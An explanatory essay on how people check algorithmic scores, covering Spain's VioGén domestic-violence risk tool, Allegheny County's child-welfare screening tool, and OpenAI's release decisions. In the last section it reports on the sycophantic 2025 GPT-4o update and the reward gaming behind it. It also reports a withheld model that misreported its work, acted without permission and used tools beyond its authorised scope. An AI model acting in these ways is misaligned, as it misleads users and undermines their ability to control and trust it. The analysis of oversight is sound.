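The professionals in the JRC's experiment followed about 55% of the AI's strongest recommendations. Spanish police officers reportedly accept about 95% of the danger scores from VioGén, a system that estimates whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. The 95% figure is of very little use for judging how many of the system's mistakes officers catch, though critics often cite it as proof that they defer to the computer.

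Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own tools. By January 2025 they had used it to make more than 7.1 million assessments for over 831,500 women. The score covers physical, sexual and psychological violence, threats, and breaches of court orders.

### From questionnaire to protection

An officer, never the woman herself, fills in the form. According to *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), the version that police used before a 2025 reform had 35 indicators, including weapons, jealousy, addiction, a recent escalation, and whether the woman has told the man she wants to leave. The officer interviews her, checks other sources where possible, and marks each indicator as present, absent or unknown. A formula then adds up the answers, using different weights that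 the ministry keeps secret, and converts the total into a risk level.

In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, the H-scale, to estimate the risk that the man will kill the woman. It uses the 13 indicators that correlated with homicide in past cases. If the result is high, the system automatically raises a rating in the bottom two levels and alerts the judge and prosecutor.

The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the ministry's security department, issued the protocol for the current version, VioGén-2, in January 2025, effective 30 June. There are now four levels, and each includes the protection from the levels below it.

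| Level | Main protection | Routine reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Safety advice, a 24-hour police contact, calls or visits | Within 60 days if a court order is in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Occasional patrols at her home, workplace and children's schools | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent checks on the man's movements, request for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent police protection in person | Within 72 hours |

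The old system had a fifth level, "negligible", below low. The ministry abolished it partly because some women with that rating later suffered serious attacks. They would now be rated low, which is less misleading but does not make the formula better at detecting danger. CCOO, a trade union confederation, lists automatic notifications and better links between institutions' databases among the other changes. The formula still does not learn from new cases.

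### A veto in one direction

The officer may raise the level the computer assigns but may not lower it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 scores are too low and 20 are too high. Even a perfect officer could correct only the 30 that are too low, so the catch rate could not exceed 60%.

This restriction makes sense because a score that is too low can lead to a woman's death, while one that is too high mostly wastes police time. It also stops an officer who doubts a woman's account from overruling a high score. But police time is limited, and unnecessary protection for one woman can leave less for another. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that VioGén classifies nine or ten women a month in Málaga as being at extreme risk, and that each needs 24-hour protection. The measures for each level are compulsory, so an officer who raises a score also creates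 work for colleagues.

The restriction applies only to the result, and officers have more freedom over the answers behind it. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that almost every indicator requires judgement, for example about whether a man's jealousy is excessive. A sceptical officer can therefore produce a lower score through the answers, without overruling the result. Officers can also redo the form for up to 72 hours before the final version goes to the judge, and later reassessments can lower the level.

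Officers are supposed to raise a score when they see signs of danger that are missing from the form. They have no clear authority to raise it because they think the formula gives too little weight to something already on the form, such as threats, and a strict reading of the rule does not cover this case.

### Attacks and killings after a low score

The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* published the ministry's figures in 2024. About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk had reported further harm. Together, these two groups made up 83% of the 92,000 active cases.

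By then, partners or former partners had killed 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén since 2007. That is about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence. The ministry would not release the 247 women's risk levels, so the newspaper analysed a judicial agency's reports from 2010 to 2022. These reports gave the risk levels of 98 women who were later killed, of whom 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk.

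An attack after a low score does not prove that the score was wrong. If the formula estimates a 14% risk for each of 100 women and 14 of them are attacked, its estimate was accurate. Whether a 14% risk justifies more protection than advice and phone calls is a moral question about where to set the levels.

The 55 deaths do not show that the score is useless either. If it were unrelated to homicide, about 83% of the victims should have had one of the two lowest ratings, but 56% did. This comparison is rough because the 83% describes active cases in 2024, while the deaths happened over many earlier years. The ministry adds that some killings came more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner. Even so, more than half of the women in these reports died after an assessment that entitled them to little protection.

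Killings are also too rare to predict well. The H-scale identified a little over 80% of homicides in the past cases that researchers used to develop it, but it also flagged about 40% of the other cases. If it were equally accurate across all reports, 0.03% of which are followed by a killing, only about one in 1,600 flagged cases would involve a woman who was later killed.

Like Amsterdam's fairness gaps, some possible errors can be seen only across many cases. Martínez, García and colleagues found that women born abroad were heavily over-represented among those killed after an earlier report between 2015 and 2021. This pattern does not show whether the score, the interview or the protection failed.

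### Evidence that the system helps

According to government figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Other changes in policing, the law or women's willingness to report could explain part of the fall.

A 2019 study by Juan José López-Ossorio and his colleagues makes a more direct comparison. López-Ossorio helped create VioGén and now leads the ministry's research on gender violence. According to Martínez Garay, 13.6% of women with police protection suffered repeat violence, compared with 38.7% in a group of 194 unprotected cases. She concludes that the protection works, but urges caution because the unprotected group is small. She also says that police had closed the unprotected cases and then reopened them after a new report. Choosing cases this way favours women who were attacked again, so it could exaggerate the benefit of protection.

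Even a sound comparison would show only that protection helps, not that the score directs it to the right women. The same study tested the score on 7,147 reports. Of the women who reported another attack within ten months, 79% had a medium rating or higher, but so did 65% of those who did not. About 9% of women rated below medium reported another attack, compared with 14.3% of all the women. Given one random woman who reported another attack and one who did not, the formula would score the first higher about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites an earlier study by López-Ossorio's team with better results, between 66% and 80%. All these figures may understate the formula's accuracy, because a high score can lead to protection that prevents the predicted attack.

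Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* objects that most studies of VioGén come from researchers who helped develop it. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, offered the ministry a free and confidential audit in 2018 but did not get approval. It then carried out its own audit using interviews and public data. López-Ossorio dismissed this audit because it did not use VioGén's data. He also worries that an external audit could endanger the women on file.

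Peer reviewers checked the developers' studies before publication, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without the data. When Martínez Garay's team asked the ministry for it, the first sample contained nothing on repeat violence and the second had only a rough substitute. Catalonia's government publishes anonymised data from the tool it uses to assess prisoners, so such data can be shared without identifying anyone. Martínez Garay still found the ministry's claim that VioGén reduces repeat violence consistent with the available information. Her team's independence from the ministry gives this judgement some weight.

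### What a 95% acceptance rate can mean

The New York Times attributes the 95% figure to officials, while AlgorithmWatch and the BBC trace it to a 2014 study they do not name. The figure therefore predates the H-scale and the 2025 protocol, so officers may behave differently now.

Even an up-to-date acceptance rate would not show whether officers were correcting the right scores. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scores are too low and officers raise 50 scores. The table shows four possible results, assuming that raising a correct score makes it wrong.

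| Scores that officers raise | Errors corrected | Correct scores changed | Wrong scores afterwards | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong ones | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Half wrong, half correct | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Random ones (on average) | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 | 5% |
| Only correct ones | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0% |

The acceptance rate is 95% in every row. In the second row, officers catch half the errors but create as many new ones. The new errors are less dangerous because they give women too much protection instead of too little.

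An acceptance rate does set an upper limit on the catch rate:

catch rate ≤ share of scores changed ÷ share of scores that are wrong.

If 20% of scores were too low and officers changed only 5% of all scores, they could correct at most a quarter of the errors. Calculating this limit for VioGén would require knowing how many of its scores are wrong.

Susana Pavlou, a co-author of a European Union report that covers VioGén, told The New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation. That may be true of some officers, but even careful officers would probably agree with the algorithm often, because they have already used their judgement to fill in the form. An officer who has recorded all the signs of danger may have no reason to change the result.

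To find out how well officers use their veto, the ministry would need to record the computer's risk level, the officer's final level and what happened to the woman afterwards. Specialists could then reassess a random sample of women whose scores officers raised and women whose scores they left alone, without seeing the score or the officer's decision. This would be a better test than comparing attacks on the two groups, because women whose scores officers raise get more protection. They might suffer no more attacks than the others even if officers had correctly identified the women in greatest danger. Trainers could also plant errors in old case files and measure what share officers catch, much as researchers have done with people who approve a coding agent's actions.

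Testing for automation bias also requires knowing what officers would have decided on their own. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies AI's influence on human decisions, recommends that people state their decision before they see the AI's. If officers often rated women at high risk but then accepted a low score, they would be deferring to the computer. If specialists later agreed with the officers' first ratings, that would show the deference was harmful. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that no studies have systematically examined how VioGén influences the police or the courts.

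### When judges rely on the same score

The police send the judge and prosecutor a computer-generated report with the answers and the risk level. The ministry's guide for officers, *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), warns that the assessment never proves the reported facts. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that the score is only one of the things she considers. She sometimes grants restraining orders to women with low scores and sometimes finds no danger when the score is high.

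In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, a 26-year-old who lived near Seville, went to the police after her husband punched and choked her. Officers interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day she asked a court for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, he killed her. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and protect her.

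The judge might have refused the order even without the score, and one case cannot show how often scores affect rulings. But AlgorithmWatch describes a 2018 case in Castellón where a judge also relied partly on a low score in refusing to stop a father from seeing his children.

A second reviewer helps most by catching errors that the first one missed. Suppose police officers catch 40% of scores that are too low, and a judge who assesses the evidence independently catches 40% of the rest. Together they catch 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 64%. If the judge relies on the score and catches only 10% of the errors that officers missed, the total falls to 46%. If the judge always follows the score, it stays at the officers' 40%.

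The judge can ask forensic specialists for a more thorough assessment. A woman may tell them things she was too frightened or distressed to tell the police. But since 2020, these specialists have been able to use the same VioGén form. Their assessment can correct a wrong answer on the form, but if they rely on the form's result, any fault in its weights will affect their conclusion too.

The court's decision also affects what the police do next. Under the 2025 protocol, officers can close a low-risk case if no court order is in force and they see no objective conditions for another attack. Before closing it, they must contact the woman at least once and reassess her risk after the court's refusal. A low score can help persuade a judge to refuse an order, and the refusal then removes an obstacle to closing the case. An officer who takes the refusal as independent evidence that the woman is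 safe may be counting the original score twice.

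## Child welfare workers who overrule a score in Allegheny County

Spanish police officers fill in the form used to calculate VioGén's score, so they may have little else to check it against. At the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the score comes from government records, while the worker has also heard the caller. Workers there often disagree with the score, and field studies suggest that many of these disagreements improve decisions.

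The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Hotline workers use it when deciding whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate the family. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017), it covers calls about problems such as poor supervision, unsafe living conditions, truancy and parents' drug use. Workers must screen in calls alleging physical or sexual abuse, because state law requires an investigation. The county receives 15,000 calls of concern a year, many about needs such as housing, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny County Human Services Plan* (2025). An investigation can bring a family help, but it can also be traumatic and end with the county taking a child away.

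### How the score works

The score runs from 1 to 20. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which combined two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did investigate. Both used records of earlier child welfare cases, crime, publicly funded mental health care and welfare benefits. The screen showed the highest score that either model gave any child in the family.

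A caseworker takes the call, looks up the family's records, judges the danger and makes a recommendation before running the tool. Deciding first, as in the experiments by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, should make a wrong score easier to resist. But the supervisor who makes the final decision sees the score along with the caseworker's report.

Supervisors can overrule the score in either direction, whereas Spanish officers can only raise a VioGén score. A foster care score of 18 or more triggers a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but a supervisor can still decline to investigate after documenting the reasons. Supervisors did this for 21% of the children whose scores met the threshold for a flag. A second version, introduced in November 2018, predicts only foster care placement, no longer uses welfare benefits as an input, and marks some calls as low enough in risk to dismiss unless a supervisor objects.

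### An accidental test

For about the first year and a half, the tool often displayed wrong scores because database queries returned zeros for some inputs. A family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to study whether workers followed wrong scores as readily as correct ones. Researchers could not ethically have set up this test themselves, because they would have had to show workers false scores for real children.

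The study covered 11,802 calls between August 2016 and December 2017. The researchers compared calls that had similar displayed scores but different correct scores, which were recalculated later. If workers had followed only the displayed score, they would have investigated these calls at the same rate regardless of the correct score. The table shows the results for displayed scores between 11 and 15.

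| Displayed score of 11–15 | Calls that workers investigated | Investigations that led to services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Workers investigated families whose scores were mistakenly low about twice as often as other families. The social workers who then visited these families were also much more likely to decide that the families needed services, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified.

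This counts against simple automation bias, which would have led workers to overlook families whom the tool failed to flag. According to counts in a follow-up, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), the fault hid the mandatory flag on 1,958 of the 2,849 calls that should have had one. These accidentally hidden flags worked much like seeded errors. Workers investigated about 77% of the calls that should have had a flag, whether or not they could see it, compared with 49% of other calls.

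Workers did take the tool into account. Before its introduction, they investigated 65% of the calls that it would have flagged and 61% of the rest. Afterward, the difference grew from 4 percentage points to 28. Most of the high-risk families had fairly high scores on the screen even without the flag. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool may also have led workers to pay more attention to a family's history.

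The evidence that workers resisted scores that were too high is weaker. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated 66% of all calls with a visible mandatory flag, but only 57% of those where the flag was wrong. The follow-up counted just 41 wrong flags, so the true rate for wrong flags could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 72%, and the difference may be due to chance.

The follow-up also found weak evidence of automation bias. Workers seemed more likely to investigate wrongly flagged families than similar families without a flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. Even so, people may defer more when they need approval to overrule a score than when they only see the score.

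The fault was also not random, because the researchers could partly predict the size of an error from the details of the case. Families with underestimated scores got services more often than other families with the same correct score, so they may have been in more danger than even the correct score indicated. The study is therefore good evidence that workers used other information, but it cannot show what share of the tool's errors they caught.

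Workers could make a better decision without realising that a score was wrong, because a caseworker who relied mainly on the call and the records would have investigated many of the same families.

### The gap between Black and white children

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions workers made from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. That policy would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers actually investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points.

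In April 2022, the county sent the researchers a corrected dataset. The one they had used contained errors in how it identified individual children and active cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Gap if the tool had decided alone | 20.0 points | 17.9 points |
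| Gap in workers' decisions with the tool | 9.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Gap in workers' decisions before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Accuracy if the tool had decided alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The original data suggested that workers narrowed the racial gap but were 4.5 points less accurate than the tool. In the corrected data, they still narrowed the gap but were 2 points more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show whether the workers or the tool were more accurate.

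The imaginary policy is also a somewhat unfair comparison because, in the corrected data, it would have investigated about 59% of the Black and white children, while workers investigated about 47%. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the tool would investigate as many calls as the workers did. The tool would then have investigated 66% of calls involving a Black child and 51% of other calls, a gap of 15 points, compared with 9 points for the workers.

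The gap in Fogliato and colleagues' data was also 9 points before the tool, so the workers had avoided adopting the tool's larger gap but had not become fairer. The county has credited the tool with reducing racial disparities in the cases it opens, but Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether the tool caused the small fall in the investigation gap, because other policies changed around the same time.

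Access to a score did seem to help in another child protection agency. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment there in which access to the score reduced the racial gap in investigations of low-scoring children. The researchers suggest that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

A smaller gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children is not always fairer. If a larger share of the reported Black children were in danger, investigating both groups at the same rate would leave more of them unprotected. But even a 7-point gap may be too large if people report Black families for behaviour that they ignore in white families. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disparity might be justified, but their data do not show how much.

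### How workers reached their decisions

Cheng and colleagues visited the hotline in July 2021, watched staff at work, and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. By then, staff were using the second version of the tool, so the interviews can only suggest reasons for the decisions made in 2016–2018.

Most of the examples involved a factor that the score left out or weighted too heavily. In one case, a friend had reported a mother of four for drug use and neglect. The score was only 11, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because of the combination of drug use, young children, dental problems and an earlier truancy report. One or two of these would not have been enough. In another case, the score was 20, partly because the family had used public mental health services more than 50 times. The child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in an investigation.

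Nine of the 13 workers thought the tool scored families with a lot of public agency contact too high and families with little contact too low. A family that pays for private therapy leaves fewer records in the county's databases than one that uses a public clinic. Black families in the county have more contact with these agencies on average, so correcting for this would tend to narrow the racial gap even if workers never thought about race.

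Five caseworkers said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported. One described a 15-year-old who needed nine root canals and had not been to the dentist for five years. The caseworker believed the dentist had not reported him because he was white. According to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, most of the workers saw the smaller racial gap as a side effect of considering the whole case.

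The figures fit that explanation, because workers disagreed with the tool in both directions for both groups. In the original data, for 22.3% of Black children and 17.6% of white children, workers declined to investigate when the tool would have selected the child. For another 13.1% of Black children and 19.5% of white children, they investigated when the tool would not have. (The paper gives the last figure as 29.5%, but its totals imply 19.5%.) Overall, workers departed from the imaginary policy for more than a third of children, whereas Spanish officers reportedly change about 5% of scores. Cheng and colleagues used corrected scores, so some of the Allegheny disagreements were with scores that workers never saw.

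Workers also sat close together, overheard each other's calls and asked each other for second opinions when they were unsure. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this evened out individual biases, but the practice was informal and they did not measure its effect.

### What made the overrides useful

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could still consult both the call and the original records. When the tool treated a family's history as zero, the correct history remained in the county's system. By contrast, the hiring and banking professionals in the JRC's experiment saw only the characteristics that their AI system had already graded.

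A second look at the same faulty data would have been much less useful. Suppose a family has six earlier reports, but the tool reads the number as zero and gives a score of 4. A worker who sees only the score has no reason to doubt it, but one who opens the records sees the six reports and can judge the family without knowing how the score went wrong.

The tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this could have helped or hurt. If the screen had listed "earlier reports: 0", workers might have spotted the mistake, or might have trusted the list and not opened the records.

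Many workers had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started later would do as well. By 2026 the tool had been in use for ten years, so some current staff have probably never screened calls without it.

Finally, workers had the authority to disagree with the score. Caseworkers could recommend against it, and supervisors could overrule even a mandatory flag. None of the studies varied one of these conditions while holding the others constant, so they cannot show how much each contributed.

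Frequent disagreement with the scores does not by itself show that workers use their discretion well. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context. Allegheny's workers gave similar reasons, but a caseworker who is wrong about a family could give them too. Stronger evidence of good judgement in Allegheny is that investigations of families with underestimated scores so often led to services.

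### A prediction of official action

The score predicts what people and agencies will do, which may differ from what happens to the child. A new report means that someone called the hotline again. Cheng and colleagues saw a case in which a divorced couple had reported each other three times and investigators had confirmed none of the allegations. The tool's designers recognised problems with predicting new reports and dropped the model that did so from the second version.

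Foster care is also an imperfect sign of abuse. Workers said some children go into care because of conflicts with their parents, while many children in danger stay at home. If the county investigates one group of families more often, it will have more opportunities to remove their children, and a model trained on those removals will rate similar families as riskier.

The score may still indicate a risk of harm. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Vaithianathan's team in which children with higher scores on the tool's second version were hospitalized for injuries more often. But the tool predicts outcomes over two years, while hotline workers usually need to know something more immediate, such as whether there is food in the house or whether a parent is too drunk to look after a baby.

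How often a worker agrees with the score is a poor measure of her judgment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reported children are in serious danger, and the county can investigate 300. The 300 highest-scoring children include 60 of those in danger. One worker always follows the score, so she investigates these 300 and finds the 60. Another replaces 100 of the 300 with children whose calls sounded more worrying. She misses 10 of the 60 but finds 30 others, for a total of 80. She agrees with the score on only 80% of calls but finds 20 more children in danger with the same number of investigations.

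The accuracy figures in the table have the same weakness. An investigation counts as correct if the county removed the child within two years or someone made another report within two months. The tool's hypothetical decisions are also scored by what happened after the workers' actual decisions. If the tool would have recommended investigating a family that the workers did not investigate, nobody knows whether an investigation would have led to foster care. Even in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study, the county decides whether a family receives services, although a social worker makes that decision after visiting the family.

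### Disabled parents and the county's defence

Critics object to the tool's use of health and welfare records. *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, a website that collects criticism of the county, lists an Associated Press report that the tool may flag parents with disabilities, and analyses by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The concern about disability is plausible because the model can use public mental health records that show a parent's psychiatric treatment.

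A worker can discount an old hospital stay that has no bearing on the child's safety, but the screen does not show whether the stay raised the score. A worker who assumes that disabled parents are dangerous also has no reason to object to a high score. The studies of race did not compare families with and without disabled parents, so they do not show whether overrides help disabled parents.

In a statement quoted by Cheng and colleagues, the county replied to the criticism about poverty by saying that, for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families without benefits received. A supervisor told the researchers that other records common among poor families, such as mental health or criminal records, could still raise the score. The second version of the tool no longer uses benefits as an input, but this change does not address the objection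 about health records.

Officials stress that the tool assists workers and does not replace them. The county has also argued that it might be unethical not to use such an accurate tool. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that an ethical analysis preceded the launch and an independent evaluation followed it. The evaluation found that accuracy improved for children whom workers chose to investigate but may have fallen slightly for the rest. This finding and the corrected figures from Stapleton and colleagues weaken the county's argument from accuracy.

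The county could recalculate past scores without the health records to see how much those records change disabled parents' scores. Deciding whether the changes are justified would require better evidence of harm to children than foster care placements.

Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS) has used the tool since 2016, according to its website. *The Number That Knocks*, an advocacy newsletter, reported in July 2026 that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination had been open since 2022, with no findings published (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026).

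## Two release decisions at OpenAI

When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, decides whether to release a model, the decision affects everyone who uses it, whereas a hotline supervisor in Allegheny County decides about one family at a time. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that had done well in tests, although some expert testers had doubts about it, and withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests. OpenAI used its system veto in both cases, but in 2025 only after the public had the model.

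### The GPT-4o update

The April update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring their answers to the quirks of the people who judge them instead of improving the answers. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

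OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour agreeable answers. Other changes in the update included better use of ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so it is uncertain how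 much of the problem came from the ratings.

An earlier and shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. For example, someone who wants to quit their job after a bad day may give a thumbs-up to an encouraging answer and a month later regret following it, but the rating records only how they felt that day.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of questions, with generally good results. It also tried the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

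The user trial was also a poor check on the new reward signal. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the update had trained the model to earn a thumbs-up. The new version could therefore do well in the trial by flattering users.

Expert testers had also talked to the model, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these subjective doubts and the good results. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

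The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could act quickly because the previous version still worked, much as Amsterdam could return to its caseworkers. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. If the update had encouraged one in 100,000 of them to make a harmful decision, it would have affected 5,000 people, and restoring the old model could not have reversed their decisions.

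OpenAI then promised to change how it approves releases. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a model. It committed to blocking releases over qualitative doubts even when user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. OpenAI planned to give long-term user satisfaction more weight in training.

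### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. "Goodhart's law" now refers to a more general warning that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise it. A thumbs-up may be a reasonable sign of a helpful answer until developers train a model to earn thumbs-ups, because the model can then learn any other behaviour that earns them, including flattery.

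A measure can mislead in this way even if all its errors are random. Suppose a company has 100 candidate versions of a model. Each version's true value, V, is drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The company cannot see V. Its dashboard shows M = V + E, where E is a measurement error drawn from the same curve, independently of V. The company releases the candidate with the highest M.

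The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve is about 2.51 on average. M is the sum of two independent draws, value and error, so its standard deviation is √2 and the highest of 100 measurements averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Value and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any measurement. The candidate with the highest measurement therefore has an average true value of about 1.77.

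| Number of candidates | Winner's average measurement | Winner's average true value | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Choosing by the measurement still helps here, because a candidate picked at random would be worth 0 on average. But the more candidates the company compares, the more the dashboard overstates the winner's value.

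The gain can vanish if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that most are modest but a few are enormous. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, for example, half are smaller than 1 but about one in 31 is larger than 20. The winner among 100 candidates then typically has a measurement of about 46, almost all of it error, and its average true value is only about 0.06. With 1,000 candidates, the average true value falls to about 0.006, so a wider search makes the choice worse.

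Anyone who knew that true values rarely exceed 3 would be suspicious of a measurement of 46. Errors on real dashboards are seldom that easy to spot, because a badly wrong score on a scale that stops at 100% may just look excellent.

A dashboard that shows only M cannot reveal the gap, even if it displays M perfectly. An overseer who knew the usual size of the errors could adjust the number down, but learning that size requires another source of evidence. If the company in the bell-curve example gives the winner a second test with independent errors, the second result will average 1.77 and will be lower than the first about 92% of the time.

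The second test helps much less if it shares the first one's errors. If the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.8, the winner's second result would average 3.19, which would look like confirmation. OpenAI's user trial had this weakness, because agreeable answers could raise both the training reward and the trial's results. A more independent test might present the same bad business plan to the model twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. If OpenAI then trained the model to pass this test, it would need a different test to check the result.

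The example understates one danger, because picking the luckiest of 100 fixed candidates is mild optimisation. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it can find a reliable way to earn undeserved ratings. Goodhart's law also does not cover every bad metric. The five-year limit in the liver score left out years of life by definition, whether or not anyone optimised the score.

### The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

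OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out complex tasks with less human help, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The New York Times also reported that the model had failed to meet safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

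Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work. It is unclear from the published explanations whether Jain, chief executive Sam Altman or a committee made the decision.

The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports Jain's statement that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two safety evaluations, which the article does not name. In some tests the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, or used external tools when doing so was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

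These faults would weaken a user's own veto over the model's actions. A user who delegates a day's work cannot refuse an action the model takes without asking, and may never learn of it if the report leaves it out.

GPT-6.1 had improved in another respect, as it was less likely to become "lazy" on difficult tasks. Mint describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent and preventing unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. Goodhart's law could explain such a pattern, since a model rewarded in training for finishing tasks may learn to finish them by ignoring limits. But OpenAI has not said that this happened.

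Two worse results are hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how large the differences were. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists about a dozen alignment tests of the earlier model, including whether it respects warnings, whether it is honest about its coding work and how it reacts to a broken search tool. If a company ran 12 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a model that was no worse than its predecessor would still produce two or more false alarms about 12% of the time. OpenAI had the scores and could judge whether the decline was real, but outsiders can't check that judgement from the press reports.

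Tests of apparently similar conduct can also give different results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

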